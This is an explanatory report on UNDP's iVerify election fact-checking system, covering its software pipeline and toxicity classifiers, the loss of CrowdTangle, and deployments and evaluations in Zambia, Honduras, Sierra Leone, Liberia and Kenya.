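# iVerify: the UNDP's fact-checking system for elections

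## What iVerify is and how its software works

iVerify is a fact-checking system for elections from the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), the UN's development agency and its largest provider of electoral assistance. A national organisation runs it in each country: its staff collect suspicious claims, look into them and publish what they find. UNDP piloted the system in Zambia and Honduras in 2021, and organisations in Kenya, Sierra Leone, Liberia and other countries have used it since.

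In UNDP's *AI-powered fact-checking tool iVerify, piloted during Zambia election, shows global promise* (2021), Gianpiero Catozzi, coordinator of the European Commission and UNDP's joint task force on electoral assistance, traced iVerify to three years of requests from UNDP country offices and their national partners. They wanted to know what to do about false claims and hate speech during elections. The Brussels task force designed iVerify with UNDP's Chief Digital Office, then asked the United Nations International Computing Centre (UNICC), which runs IT services for UN bodies, to help build it. UNICC released the first working version on 20 July 2021, just over three weeks before Zambia voted on 12 August (UNICC, 2021). By 4 August the system held 13 fact-checked stories.

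UNDP offers countries the iVerify software as part of a support package that also includes training, help with finding partners, and plans for communication and outreach, according to the system's home page, *iVerify*. The agency says it will deploy iVerify only after an assessment, so that it goes to impartial and credible organisations.

Misinformation is false information that people share without meaning to deceive, and also the general term when the intent is unknown. Disinformation is false information that someone makes or spreads to deceive. UNDP's *Information Integrity for Electoral Institutions and Processes* (2024) reprints the UN's definition of hate speech, which covers language that attacks or demeans people for their religion, ethnicity, gender or other aspects of their identity. Hate speech and false statements can overlap, but either can occur without the other, which affects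 how the software works. A fact-check is a published article that examines a claim, cites evidence and gives a verdict such as true, false or misleading. The host organisation is the national body that runs iVerify, such as a media council or a journalists' association.

### An open system

iVerify's code is public. In June 2022 UNDP (2022) announced that the Digital Public Goods Alliance had added iVerify to its registry, as the first entry aimed at misinformation. A digital public good is openly licensed software, data or content that the alliance has found to meet its standard. The registry entry, the Digital Public Goods Alliance's *iVerify*, gives the licence as AGPL-3.0. Anyone may run and change the code under that licence, but whoever offers a changed version over a network must share the changes with its users.

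The status is easy to over-read. In the original application the Digital Public Goods Alliance asked UNDP about licensing, ownership, documentation, privacy, technical standards and protection from harm. It did not ask for evidence that fact-checks reach voters or change what they believe. The status also needs renewing. The alliance last completed an evaluation in September 2024, UNDP applied again in July 2025, and on its newer site the Digital Public Goods Alliance still listed iVerify as a digital public good while a reviewer worked through the renewal in January 2026. (That site dates the status from May 2023, which cannot be squared with UNDP's announcement eleven months earlier.)

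### An item's path through the system

UNDP describes iVerify's design in the introductory file of its code repository, *iVerify Apps*. The system has five custom components and three outside ones, and much of the custom code moves items from one outside product to another. The central component is Meedan Check, an open-source workspace from the non-profit Meedan, where fact-checkers receive, examine and label items.

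The public can send in claims through a tipline, using WhatsApp, text messages or a form on the iVerify website. When someone pastes the address of a story into the form, the software creates a matching item in Check. Staff can also add items by hand.

In the original design, the other route was automatic. Staff saved searches in CrowdTangle, a Meta tool that tracked public posts on Facebook, Instagram and Reddit. A program called Triage collected the results and passed each text to a classifier, either Detoxify or Perspective, which returned a toxicity score estimating how abusive the text was. Triage created an item in Check only if the score exceeded a threshold the operators had chosen.

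Human reviewers then take over. According to the method on UNDP's home page, they decide whether the item contains a checkable claim or hate speech, as opposed to an opinion. They contact the author or the person quoted first, then consult public data, experts and the relevant authorities. Three reviewers check every story. The process is slow and depends on other people's cooperation. Mwenya Maliseela Serah, a fact-checker in the Zambian pilot, told UNDP that politicians sometimes did not answer, or felt threatened by the call.

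The reviewers then choose a rating. The software's settings include true, false, partly false, misleading and inconclusive, plus a label for items out of scope. When the reviewers publish the report in Check, a program called Publisher copies it to a public WordPress site, where readers see the rating next to the evidence. The team can revise the report later if new evidence emerges.

A dashboard tracks where items came from, how the team tagged them, and how quickly it responded to and resolved them. These figures describe the fact-checkers' workload, but they don't show whether anyone who saw a false claim later saw the correction.

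### What the classifier measures

Detoxify is a free software library from Unitary, a content-moderation company. Unitary's *How well can we detoxify comments online?* describes three models, each trained on data from a public competition that Jigsaw, a technology unit of Google's parent company, organised. The "original" model learned from Wikipedia comments labelled for threats, obscenity, insults and identity-based hate. The "unbiased" model learned from Civil Comments, a collection of online comments, with extra labels for mentions of identity. The "multilingual" model drew on both collections. The models score text for the kinds of abuse labelled in their training data.

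In Unitary's own examples, the sentence "I am tired of writing this stupid essay" scores 99.70%, but only 0.05% without the word "stupid". The models also detect some things beyond rude vocabulary, since a plainly worded claim that women are less clever than men scores 91.41%. UNDP describes Detoxify as an algorithm that detects hate speech, but that description is too narrow, because the essay sentence is not hate speech. Detoxify detects a wider and vaguer category, and Unitary recommends it as a way to flag extreme cases faster.

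Suppose, for example, that a host organisation sets the threshold at 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. One post calls a candidate a thieving idiot and correctly reports that the candidate missed a court date. It scores 0.9, and Triage queues it. Another post is a forged notice from the electoral commission, written in courteous official language, telling voters in one district that polling has moved to the following day. It scores 0.05, so no fact-checker sees it unless someone sends it to the tipline or a staff member finds it. Lowering the threshold to 0.04 would catch the notice, but it would also queue every other post that scores above 0.04, true or not.

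How much the filter helps find false posts depends on how often they are also abusive. Take 10,000 posts, again an invented number, of which 500 are false. If a tenth of both true and false posts exceed the threshold, the queue holds 1,000 posts, 50 of them false. The share of false posts is still 5%, and the filter leaves out 450 of them. If false posts are instead twice as likely as true ones to exceed the threshold, the queue holds 100 false posts and 950 true ones. The false share rises to about 9.5%, but the filter still leaves out 400 false posts. UNDP's documentation gives no such figures for any country, so the size of any gain is unknown.

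The classifier is still useful as a reasonable first pass at finding hate speech, one of iVerify's two targets. The saved searches also did some sorting, because people chose what to search for. But the classifier detects abuse, so finding false claims is left to people. This fits a later study of 1,093 published fact-checking items, *Comparing Fact-checking Efforts across Five Countries in Sub-Saharan Africa*, which describes fact-checkers as gatekeepers who chose which news to check.

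Language also limits what the filter can catch. Unitary trained its multilingual model on English, French, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Turkish and Russian, and advises against testing it on other languages. English covers part of the online debate in Zambia and Kenya, and Spanish covers most of it in Honduras, but the list does not include Bemba, Swahili or Sierra Leone's Krio. In its guidance for countries adopting iVerify, UNDP (2023) concedes that machines "still do not know many local languages" and calls a human element essential.

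In 2017, users of Perspective found that it gave "I am a gay black woman" a toxicity score of 87%, apparently because words for identities often appeared near abuse in the training data. Unitary built its "unbiased" model to reduce this kind of bias. Mark Belinsky, then at UNDP's Chief Digital Office, said in 2021 that the team had chosen Detoxify after comparing many tools and had put a lot of effort into limiting bias. UNDP's application to the registry lists an audit of the algorithms for bias but does not include the results. UNDP's introductory file does not specify which of the three Detoxify models iVerify loads.

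### Claim matching

The other use of machine learning is Meedan Check's claim matching, which recognises when a new item repeats one already checked. It gets less attention, although it is closer to the daily work of fact-checking. UNDP calls it "human-in-the-loop", meaning that people stay involved in the matching.

Claim matching saves fact-checkers work when many people send in the same claim. If, for example, forty people forward the same rumour about ballot papers to a tipline, the fact-checkers need to investigate it only once and can reuse their verdict for the other thirty-nine messages. Because claim matching relies on human verdicts and does not judge whether a rumour is true, it would reuse a wrong verdict in the same way, and it does not help with claims that nobody has checked before.

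### What happened to the automated intake

Meta shut CrowdTangle down on 14 August 2024. Nine days later, in *Why the Loss of CrowdTangle Signals Trouble for Civic Tech Products*, Belinsky (2024) called it a core component of iVerify and wrote that tools like iVerify were now "hamstrung". He credited iVerify's connection to CrowdTangle with helping to detect false narratives before they gained traction. The documented design does not fully support this claim, because CrowdTangle could show staff which posts were spreading and Triage could pick out the abusive ones, but neither tested whether a post was true.

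In its registry application, UNDP had said that iVerify would keep working without access to the platforms' data, with manual submission replacing the automatic process. So the tipline, investigations, verdicts and website could continue, but iVerify lost the means of finding claims that nobody had reported.

Meta offers a successor, the Meta Content Library, which Belinsky considered inadequate. According to *Meta Content Library*, a guide from the investigative journalism group Bellingcat, the tool is for vetted academic and non-profit researchers. Applications usually take two to four weeks to review but can take three to six months, a long wait for a host organisation preparing for a vote. Meta also limits downloads mostly to posts from verified profiles, pages with at least 15,000 followers or likes, and profiles with at least 25,000 followers. Posts from a small local account where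 a rumour starts would therefore be excluded.

UNDP's later descriptions of iVerify do not mention a replacement for CrowdTangle. A copy of the introductory file from February 2025, six months after CrowdTangle closed, still included an instruction for new users to get a CrowdTangle account. The same instruction appears in *iVerify Apps*, a listing linked to UNDP's repository on Ecosyste.ms, which indexes open-source software. In autumn 2025, Ecosyste.ms recorded a change to the code made about two months earlier. The record does not show what changed, so it is unclear whether the change added a new data source.

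UNDP may have moved this kind of monitoring to a sister tool, eMonitor+. According to UNDP's March 2024 manual, eMonitor+ collects thousands of items a day from social media, websites and offline media and analyses them with AI under the direction of human monitors. UNDP's comparison of the two systems lists "automated collection" from Meta's data system for eMonitor+, but only "external use" of it for iVerify. This division of labour was already visible when the manual came out, before CrowdTangle closed. More recently, UNDP's *Monitoring Digital Media during Nepal’s 2026 Elections* reported on the use of eMonitor+ there and suggested that Nepal's electoral commission adopt it for local elections.

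The scoring stage is also losing Perspective, an online service that receives text from a program and returns a score. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says the service will run until 31 December 2026. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access after February and is not giving users direct help with moving to a replacement. The loss extends well beyond iVerify. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) treats the service as measurement infrastructure for research on language and online behaviour. The damage to iVerify is limited because Detoxify does the same job and operators can run it on their own server. However, Detoxify can only score the posts it receives, and CrowdTangle, iVerify's documented source of posts, is gone.

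### How UNDP describes the AI

UNDP's public description of iVerify changed between 2021 and 2023. A 2021 headline called it an "AI-powered fact-checking tool". The 2022 announcement called it "an automated fact-checking tool" and said AI and human fact-checkers together determined whether election stories were true. In its monitoring and evaluation framework, UNDP (2023) kept the word "automated" but added "elements of manual input and verification". This wording reverses the proportions in the documented design, in which people did the verifying and automation helped to find, sort and publish items.

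The 2024 manual no longer emphasises AI in iVerify. It describes iVerify as "a fact-checking system, with a digital platform at its core", while AI features prominently in its description of eMonitor+. It mentions Perspective and Detoxify only in its list of technical features. In April 2024 UNDP's home page for the system, *iVerify*, described a tool that national stakeholders use to identify false information. By July 2026 the page described a tool to verify information "flagged by the general public" and did not mention AI or automated searches. Announcements from individual countries also describe iVerify without emphasising AI. When Zambia relaunched its version in February 2026, UNDP (2026) called it "a national fact-checking and response mechanism", and EU4Armenia (2026) presented the new Armenian platform as a simple way for citizens to submit stories for checking.

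The plainer wording was in print by March and April 2024, before CrowdTangle closed in August, so the loss of the tool does not quite explain it. Meta had announced the closure in March, however, so it may have played some part. UNDP has given no reason for the change on these pages. The wording was not entirely new either, since the European Commission's *Fighting disinformation to support elections in Zambia*, an account of the 2021 pilot, had already called iVerify a "fact-checking and response mechanism".

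UNDP still uses the older language about AI in some places. On a project page that was online in June 2026, also titled UNDP's *iVerify*, it wrote of "combining artificial intelligence with human validation" in Kenya's 2022 election. UNDP still labels the code "AI-powered" on GitHub, and the digital public goods registry uses the same phrase.

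## Where iVerify has been used and what the records show

At least eleven countries have adopted iVerify since 2021. UNDP and its partners have described in some detail the deployments in Zambia, Honduras, Sierra Leone and Liberia. Most of these accounts come from UNDP, the donors who paid for the work, or the organisations that did it. They are good evidence for plain facts, such as who the fact-checkers were and how many articles they published, but much weaker evidence about effects. None of them describes a comparison between people who saw iVerify's fact-checks and similar people who did not, which would be needed to learn whether iVerify changed what voters believed.

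| Country | Host organisation | Launch | Election | Time between | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zambia (pilot) | Panos Institute Southern Africa | 20 July 2021 (first working version) | 12 August 2021 | 23 days before | Relaunched in 2026 |
| Honduras | Journalism degree at CEUTEC | Late 2021, exact day unclear | 28 November 2021 | Unclear | A university fact-checker called Chekiá was running in 2026 |
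| Kenya | Media Council of Kenya | 2022 | 9 August 2022 | – | Used in the 2022 election |
| Sierra Leone | Sierra Leone Association of Journalists | 5 April 2023 | 24 June 2023 | 80 days before | Still active in September 2025 |
| Liberia | Local Voices Liberia | By 8 June 2023 | 10 October 2023 | At least four months before | UNDP handed it over in April 2024 |
| Nigeria | International Press Centre | 7 December 2023 | 25 February 2023 | About nine months after | On UNDP's list of adopters in September 2025 |
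| Zambia (relaunch) | Panos Institute Southern Africa | 17 February 2026 | 13 August 2026 | 177 days before | Active during the 2026 election |

Zambia's relaunch came just under six months before the vote, slightly later than the recommended six to nine months. Liberia's launch is harder to date, but UNDP's *Debunking disinformation* (2023) says the system there had already launched by 8 June. UNDP said in November 2021 that its team had started work on Liberia's 2023 elections.

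iVerify launched in Nigeria after the 2023 presidential election, about three years before the next one. The International Press Centre, a Nigerian media organisation, planned to recruit full-time fact-checkers and freelance journalists, as Akinwale reported in *IPC Launches App to Tackle Misinformation, Fake News*. At the launch, the centre's director said it also planned to train 1,000 fact-checkers across the country's 36 states before the 2027 elections. That figure was a target, so it doesn't show how many people the centre has trained since.

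In September 2025, UNDP's *Universal Access to Information* listed Nigeria, Pakistan, Madagascar, North Macedonia and the Democratic Republic of Congo as adopters. Armenia followed in 2026. UNDP's list gives no host organisations or dates, so "adopted" could mean anything from a signed agreement to a team publishing every day.

### Zambia

The Panos Institute Southern Africa, a development organisation with offices in Lusaka, hosted the pilot. The Electoral Commission of Zambia was a willing partner because, according to UNDP's Saré Knoope, false information was obstructing its work. The iVerify team wrote a chapter for the commission's media handbook, which trainers used with journalists in all ten provinces. UNDP also considered Zambia a fairly easy place to start. Mathilde Vougny, of UNDP's electoral assistance team in Brussels, said political disinformation in Zambia was at an early stage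 and came from inside the country.

The election was tenser than the team had expected. Fact-checkers had barely finished their training when they had to question the people involved about inflammatory claims, and one politician threatened to bomb the Panos offices. Vougny said the team focused mainly on the quality of its checks. UNDP's account from that November does not give the number of fact-checks published, but UNDP does report that on several occasions the producers of false content removed it and published retractions because of an iVerify report. UNDP does not name the outlets or the stories, so outsiders cannot easily confirm this.

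According to the European Commission, a story spread widely on election day that an electoral officer was manipulating votes. Some people had misunderstood what a biometric machine for verifying voters was doing, and an angry crowd gathered. Kondwani Thindwa, an iVerify fact-checker, helped refute the story, and the Commission credits Thindwa's "timely action" with stopping it from undermining the election.

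This is plausible, since the rumour rested on a specific misunderstanding that someone who knew the machine could correct. But the claim is hard to judge because the Commission, a partner in iVerify, does not give the location, explain how Thindwa's correction reached the crowd, or describe what the crowd did next. Thindwa "helped" refute the story, so other people were probably explaining the machine too, and the crowd might have dispersed without iVerify.

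UNDP's main practical lesson from the pilot was to start months earlier, especially with training. When UNDP and Panos relaunched the system as iVerify Zambia 2.0, they had almost six months instead of three weeks. UNDP (2026) said the new version combined "AI-enabled monitoring and early-warning systems" with human verification. It did not say what software does the monitoring or where the posts now come from. CrowdTangle, the original source of posts, had closed eighteen months earlier.

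iVerify Zambia now works under a coalition of media organisations, civil society groups, government bodies and digital platforms. The coalition's chair, Patricia Luhanga, is also the electoral commission's corporate affairs manager, according to UNDP's *Truth in the Time of tailored Algorithms* (2026). This is an awkward position for a fact-checker, because some of the most damaging rumours in August 2026 were about the commission.

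One of these was a fabricated video of the commission's chairperson under arrest. Sikananu wrote in *When the Fakes Borrow the Trust*, a guest essay for the media organisation RNW Media, that iVerify debunked it. The researcher Blessing Vava, who spent a month in Zambia studying the election, writes in This Is Africa's *Democracy in code* that iVerify documented manipulated political content, allegations about electoral officials and fabricated documents. Vava also describes forged copies of the GEN-20 form, which records official results, and an invented order from State House, the president's office, to shut down the internet.

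iVerify was only one source of corrections. Vava credits State House and unnamed fact-checkers with exposing the invented order. When posts claimed that UN observers had congratulated a candidate, the UN answered them directly. UN Zambia's *UN Does Not Have an Electoral Observation Mandate in Zambia* (2026), published the day after the vote, explained that the UN had sent no observers.

The two essays are useful because neither comes from UNDP. They confirm that iVerify was operating during the 2026 election, although neither gives a count of its fact-checks. Sikananu also doubts how much such work can achieve. Fact-checkers work almost entirely on the open web, while the rumours that matter most spread through private WhatsApp groups, where people trust a message because it comes from a cousin or a workmate. Sikananu argues that by the time a correction appears, the claim has already spread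 through networks that the correction cannot reach.

Anyone in a WhatsApp group can send a suspicious message to a tipline and post the answer back to the group, but this depends on someone doubting the message and taking the trouble to check it. Fact-checkers also cannot see how far a private rumour has spread or whether their correction reached the same people, so even a well-funded study would struggle to measure iVerify's reach in private groups.

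### Honduras

In Honduras, UNDP first had to find a host that people would trust. Gabriel van Oppen, whom UNDP sent to support the system there, said that people quickly accuse anyone involved in an election of being close to a party. UNDP chose the journalism programme at CEUTEC, a university college that national partners already respected. Fourth-year students had to take part to graduate and, with the iVerify team's help, checked claims from the public. The European Union paid for the project, according to UNDP's *In Honduras, iVerify partners with local university to support national elections* (2022).

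The Zambian work helped developers prepare the Honduran platform in one month, compared with five for Zambia. UNDP treated the deployment as a test of whether iVerify could be adapted to a different country. It succeeded in that limited sense, as the team had a working site and published fact-checks on it.

Over the election period, more than 1,700 users visited the site to request fact-checks, and the team published 37 reports. That is about one report for every 46 requests if each visitor sent in one claim. The real gap was probably smaller, because many visitors may have asked about the same rumour and some may have sent nothing. Still, the students could probably check only a small part of what the public wanted checked.

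The students also faced organised campaigns. Van Oppen said that a false story created in the morning could reach nearly the whole country by night. The EU Election Observation Mission (2021) identified Facebook accounts, some created only days before the vote, that spread disinformation and insults about presidential candidates and paid for advertisements to reach more people. It also found automated Twitter accounts posting messages for and against the main candidates. As designed, iVerify's automatic searches did not cover Twitter, so the students would have learned of the campaigns there only through tips or their own monitoring.

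The output figures for Honduras and the description of the partnership come from only one UNDP article, published about ten weeks after the vote (dated in the EU Election Observation Mission's *Honduras 2021 Informe final*, 2022). UNDP hoped that a new class of students would take over each year, but the article was published too early to show whether that happened.

UNDP later returned to the idea of a university fact-checker. Radio América reported in *Se unen esfuerzos contra la desinformación y la violencia política* that UNDP had signed an agreement with a Honduran university, which laid the basis for a new platform, Chekiá, with the 2025 election particularly in mind. In June 2026 UNITEC (2026), the university that CEUTEC belongs to, described running Chekiá with its students and teachers, with support from UNDP and funding from Spain. It also ran eMonitor+, UNDP's media-monitoring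 system. Chekiá closely resembles the 2021 project, but neither source calls it iVerify, and it may use different software.

### Sierra Leone

Most people in Sierra Leone could not have read iVerify's website. Almost three-quarters had no internet access in 2023, according to UNDP, while more than 70% listened to the radio for information. Ransford Wright, national coordinator of the Independent Radio Network, said about 10% of people used social media and that the platform would not be widely used unless radio made it popular.

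So the partners built radio into the project. The Sierra Leone Association of Journalists hosted iVerify and led a team of eight fact-checkers and two coordinators. People sent in articles, pictures and videos through WhatsApp, Facebook Messenger and Twitter, and the team published its findings online. Marian Bangura, one of the fact-checkers, told VOA that the team also used software to check photographs for signs of editing.

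The Independent Radio Network then aired verified stories in a weekly programme, along with advice on voting and recognising false claims. It broadcast more often in the four weeks before the election, as The Communication Initiative's *iVerify Project* describes. BBC Media Action, the BBC's international charity, trained the fact-checkers, ran sessions for local journalists and social media influencers, and made public service announcements with local comedians. The money came from the UN Peacebuilding Fund, UNDP, Ireland, the European Union, Canada and Iceland, as Kanu reported in *UN urges political tolerance & peaceful communication* (2023).

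Radio may have helped iVerify reach voters whom a website would have missed. By 2025 the network was broadcasting fact-checks on more than 40 stations. UNDP wrote that millions of people heard these and the media literacy programmes, but did not say how it had estimated the audience. Broadcasting corrections may also spread rumours, because some listeners can hear a rumour that started on Facebook for the first time through its correction. A listener survey could help determine which effect was larger.

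BBC Media Action led the project's research. Its country director, Edward Kargbo, said the research helped the partners "understand the scale of the problem". Knowing how much false information people encounter is useful for planning, but it doesn't show whether the broadcasts changed anyone's mind.

The claims of success came from the partners' own impressions. At a workshop in September 2023, Wright said iVerify had "come a long way" in reducing the spread of false information, and had taught many people that social media posts can be untrue whoever writes them. A coordinator, whom UNDP called "Peter" to protect his identity, had predicted before the vote that most politicians would think twice before lying. Both claims are reasonable, and Wright and Peter knew the country well, but both worked on the project and neither gave figures.

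The publishing record is firmer. According to UNDP's *iVerify partners take stock of the fact-checking platform* (2023), the team had checked 170 stories by September 2023, including 40 in election week, when false claims could do most harm. MFWA, a West African media foundation, reported that the project was planned to run for nine months and end on 20 December 2023. Work continued after that date. In October 2024 UNDP (2024) described further iVerify training for journalists and influencers, and by September 2025 the team had checked more than 450 stories.

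The team's average output fell from about 31 stories a month up to September 2023 to about 12 a month over the following two years. That is still notable for a project designed around one election, since many such efforts end when the election funding runs out.

### Liberia

Local Voices Liberia, a network of journalists, opened a fact-checking desk in 2021 with European Union support, before iVerify arrived. For the 2023 elections, the network trained 15 fact-checkers, who travelled to all 15 counties, and produced a weekly radio programme on the station OK FM. Its director, Alpha Daffae Senkpeni, said the staff had previously had to follow Facebook pages and newspapers by hand, and that iVerify made the work faster. This account is believable because Senkpeni was well placed to judge the fact-checkers' working conditions.

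During the elections, iVerify and other methods tracked 219 claims, and Local Voices published 51 fact-check reports, according to UNDP (2024). In one case, bloggers posted on Facebook about an election commission pickup truck displaying a banner of the ruling party. The posts suggested that the commission was taking sides, a serious charge in a country with a fragile peace. Local Voices found that the posts were disinformation. UNDP's *iVerify Tool Transforms Fact-Checking on Social Media* (2024) reports that the posts had caused tension, but does not explain how the team reached its finding or how many people saw the correction.

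UNDP made a stronger claim about removals. Lenka Homolkova, its chief technical adviser on the elections project, said that content Local Voices flagged as false "was taken down from social media" and that she had seen this happen. Removing a false post can limit its spread, and removals would be easy to measure with a list of links and dates. However, UNDP gave no number and did not say whether the platforms or the people who posted them had removed the posts. By November 2024, its article quoted Homolkova as saying that the removals demonstrated "the tool's effectiveness", but one official's memory of a few removals is not enough evidence for that claim.

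UNDP's Independent Evaluation Office later reviewed the agency's whole programme in Liberia, interviewing 109 people. UNDP's *Independent Country Programme Evaluation* (2025) calls the electoral support a "standout success" and lists iVerify among the channels that improved public information. It does not measure iVerify's results separately. It also repeats a figure from the electoral project's annual report of more than 200 claims "tracked, verified, and made public". That figure does not fit with 51 published reports, unless each report covered about four claims. More likely, someone reported the number of claims received as the number checked.

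The evaluators found that electoral complaints and violence had fallen since 2017. iVerify may have contributed, but so may other parts of the same electoral support, which included biometric voter registration, pledges by political parties to keep the peace, and training for 4,000 law enforcement officers. Because so much changed at once, comparing the two elections cannot isolate the effect of fact-checking.

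UNDP handed the platform over to Local Voices on 8 April 2024. Officials from the election commission, the European Union, Sweden and the United States praised it at the ceremony, and UNDP called for national ownership. Senkpeni asked for money, saying that fact-checking had to continue between elections or "all the gains will be reversed".

Until then, iVerify Liberia had depended on Ireland, Sweden, the European Union and the UN Peacebuilding Fund, according to Local Voices Liberia's *About iVerify*. When UNDP's support ended, the network kept the Meedan Check workspace and found other donors for its staff and training. Local Voices Liberia's *Funding* lists $49,564 from a media project of USAID, the US aid agency, and $159,903 from a project that the European Union co-financed and that was to run from July 2024 to June 2026. Internews, an international media-support organisation that had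 also backed iVerify, managed both.

The handover therefore partly worked. Local Voices kept its fact-checking desk and some useful software but still relied on foreign donors. The US government closed USAID in 2025 and the European grant was due to end in June 2026, so the desk would have needed new funding by the second half of 2026.

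## Kenya's 2022 election: the evaluation and the problem of timing

After Kenya's general election of 9 August 2022, UNDP commissioned an evaluation of iVerify, partly to learn how to measure the effect of projects like it. Most of the lessons UNDP published from the evaluation are about starting earlier. A separate study of Kenyan fact-checking suggests that everyone was short of time, including organisations with years of experience.

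### A late start in a crowded field

The Media Council of Kenya, the host organisation, launched iVerify on 1 July, 39 days before the vote. Zambia had only 23 days, but Kenya already had established fact-checkers. Less than a week before the launch, The Star (2022) listed Africa Check, PesaCheck, AFP Fact Check, Piga Firimbi and Fumbua, a collaborative journalism project, among those working there.

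iVerify's main addition was supposed to be local knowledge. Victor Bwire, a media trainer at the council, said there were "virtual desks" of fact-checkers across all 47 counties, as Teyie reported in *MCK launches fact-check platform to stop spread of fake news* (2022). Anyone who doubted a report from Wajir, in the north-east, could have colleagues there look into it. This would have filled a real gap. In GPPi's *To Save Elections From Disinformation, Fact-Checking Is Only the First Response* (2023), a commentary from a Berlin think tank, the argument is that fact-checkers based in capitals take longer to trace and correct claims in local languages.

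The network was probably smaller than it sounded. The council's chief executive, David Omwoyo, spoke of 71 full-time media analysts, and Okata (2022), in *New tool helps media in Kenya combat spread of false information*, reported a team of more than 70 fact-checkers. But UNDP's *Terminal Evaluation (TE) of the Consolidating Democratic Dividends for Sustainable Transformation Project* (2024), a consultants' report on the wider project that included iVerify, says the council trained 19 fact-checkers. Nineteen people could not have staffed a desk in every county. Omwoyo may have been counting all the council's media monitors.

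The 19 gave feedback on 255 items from the public, or one for roughly every 55,000 of the more than 14 million votes cast in the presidential election. In Honduras, a much smaller country, more than 1,700 people had visited the site to request fact-checks. Visitors and items are different measures, but the Kenyan figure still suggests that few people knew about the tipline or chose to use it.

Okata describes how journalists could also send in a claim before they published or broadcast it, a use that a count of items from the public would miss. Two fact-checkers examined each item and a team leader reviewed their findings. Moreno Ocampo Junior, a journalist in Nakuru, admitted that reporters sometimes got carried away at rallies and repeated politicians' statements without checking them. If iVerify caught a false claim before it went out, nobody would have to correct it afterwards. This may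 have been its most promising role in Kenya, but it depended on journalists knowing the service existed.

### What the evaluators learned

GPPi quotes an assessment in which UNDP found that the short timeframe had caused a "lack of awareness" of iVerify, and therefore a lack of buy-in, among journalists and civil society organisations.

Katerina Tsetsura, Prisca Ngondo and Dane Kiambi led the evaluation between September and November 2022. (Tsetsura is the lead author of *Comparing Fact-checking Efforts across Five Countries in Sub-Saharan Africa*, the later study of 1,093 items.) The team assessed iVerify's relevance, impact, effectiveness, efficiency, cohesion and sustainability, using criteria that UNDP modelled on the OECD's standard ones for judging aid projects. They interviewed people who knew the project and ran a survey that included an open question about how to improve iVerify.

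UNDP does not appear to have published the full evaluation, though its consultants listed the report among the wider project's products in 2024. The passage GPPi quotes may come from that report, since it is in neither the monitoring framework nor the guidance that UNDP published in 2023. UNDP published six lessons as an annex to the framework, but left out the number of people surveyed, their answers and the findings on impact.

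The evaluation's timing also limited what it could find. The team started after the vote, so it could not ask voters what they believed before iVerify launched and then follow them through the campaign.

The most specific lesson is to launch six to nine months before an election, which in Kenya meant between early November 2021 and early February 2022. The wider project began only on 19 November 2021, leaving less than twelve weeks before the later date to choose a host organisation, adapt the software and train the staff. The delay so began well before the Media Council's launch. UNDP's consultants found similar trouble across the project, including slow government approval, late payments and a budget of $8.22 million against an estimated need of $25.6 million. UNDP had already drawn the same lesson from Zambia in 2021 but had not managed to act on it in Kenya.

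The evaluators wanted fact-checkers and managers trained at least six months before an election, to improve their work and reduce bias. They also wanted promotion to journalists, editors, media managers and unions to start by then, with a communication plan and budget in place before implementation began. The call for earlier promotion fits the experience in Kenya, where newsrooms that had not heard of iVerify could not use it.

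They also called for proper vetting of the host organisation, in consultation with independent media, civil society and other donors. The annex gives no reason for this advice, but the Kenyan launch shows one reason vetting could matter. Esther Koimett, a senior government official, said iVerify would help "restore law and order" on social media, and the fact-checkers were to work with the National Cohesion and Integration Commission, a state body that fights hate speech. Opposition supporters may find it hard to trust a fact-checker that the government presents this way.

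Another lesson was to keep iVerify running between elections, because some of the most potent false claims start before the campaign. The evaluators added that running it continuously would probably deter people from spreading falsehoods at election time, but the annex gives no evidence for this.

UNDP went further in its 2023 guidance for countries adopting iVerify, suggesting that the system may sometimes work best as a complement to better-known initiatives. In Kenya, for example, the county desks could have passed local claims to Africa Check and PesaCheck, which already had an audience. Instead, the council launched another national platform less than six weeks before the vote.

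The guidance also recommends regular meetings where people from every region and language group compare the false stories they are seeing, a shared online archive of known narratives and accounts, and distribution through local radio. UNDP warns that no single template suits every country. It ranks community resilience, including people's ability to spot false information themselves, among the most effective long-term defences, but cites no trial to support this.

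### Six conditions and a conclusion

The evaluation also informed a theory of change, which is a planner's account of how a project should produce its results. According to UNDP, iVerify can minimise the spread and impact of false and harmful information, and improve access to accurate information, if six conditions hold:

1. The country has a clear need that a digital system could help to meet.
2. The technology and the skills of the national organisations are fit for the purpose.
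3. An independent, impartial and professional national organisation with strong networks adopts the system.
4. Journalists and other content creators know enough about the system to use it in their work.
5. Civil society, government, the media and private companies keep up a joint response.
6. The public, including marginalised communities, knows how to verify information and find verified information through the system.

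These conditions are sensible but not sufficient for the whole conclusion. Suppose a country meets all six, and a forged notice starts circulating in family WhatsApp groups on a Thursday. Someone sends it to the tipline on Saturday. Skilled, impartial staff publish a fact-check on Monday, and newspapers report it. Most people who saw the notice know about iVerify, but they never look the notice up because it came from a relative and seemed genuine, and by Monday they have already forwarded it.

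The list does not require that fact-checkers find a claim early, that their correction reach the people who saw the claim, or that those people believe the correction. The conditions do support the more modest part of the conclusion. If a trustworthy organisation publishes accurate fact-checks and the public knows where to find them, access to accurate information has improved.

The word "can" makes the theory hard to test, because a failure in one country would not show that iVerify could never succeed. Kenya would not have been a fair test anyway, because the country did not meet the fourth condition if UNDP's assessment of journalists' awareness was right.

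### What UNDP planned to measure

Most indicators in the monitoring framework count activity, awareness or reach. They include signed agreements, stories verified, journalists who have heard of iVerify, media mentions, website visits and shares on social media. The measure of training is how confident fact-checkers say they feel.

A few indicators are more informative. The average time needed to verify a claim would show whether the team was getting faster, and the percentage of disinformation trends debunked would show how much of the problem it was covering. But the framework, like the records from other countries, does not compare voters who saw the fact-checks with similar voters who did not.

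Without that comparison, even large figures are hard to interpret. Ten thousand people might read a fact-check because they already doubted the claim. Supporters of the candidate a correction helps might share it widely among themselves. The number of stories verified could rise because the team was working better or because more false stories were circulating.

A comparison group need not have cost much more. UNDP already planned to measure journalists' and voters' awareness of iVerify at the start, middle and end of an election, and recommended setting aside 15% of the budget for monitoring and evaluation. A host organisation could recruit volunteers, send fact-checks by WhatsApp to a random half of them, and then ask everyone about the same claims. The other half could receive the fact-checks afterwards.

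UNDP's consultants met the same problem in 2024. They found that the wider project lacked suitable baseline data and had done little to monitor outcomes, so they judged its effectiveness mainly by its outputs. The part of the project that included iVerify had two indicators, the number of citizen groups supported and the circulation of content on gender equality, inclusion and accountability. Neither concerns false claims. The consultants still credited iVerify, media campaigns and training for journalists with contributing to factual coverage, though their figures cannot show whether this is true.

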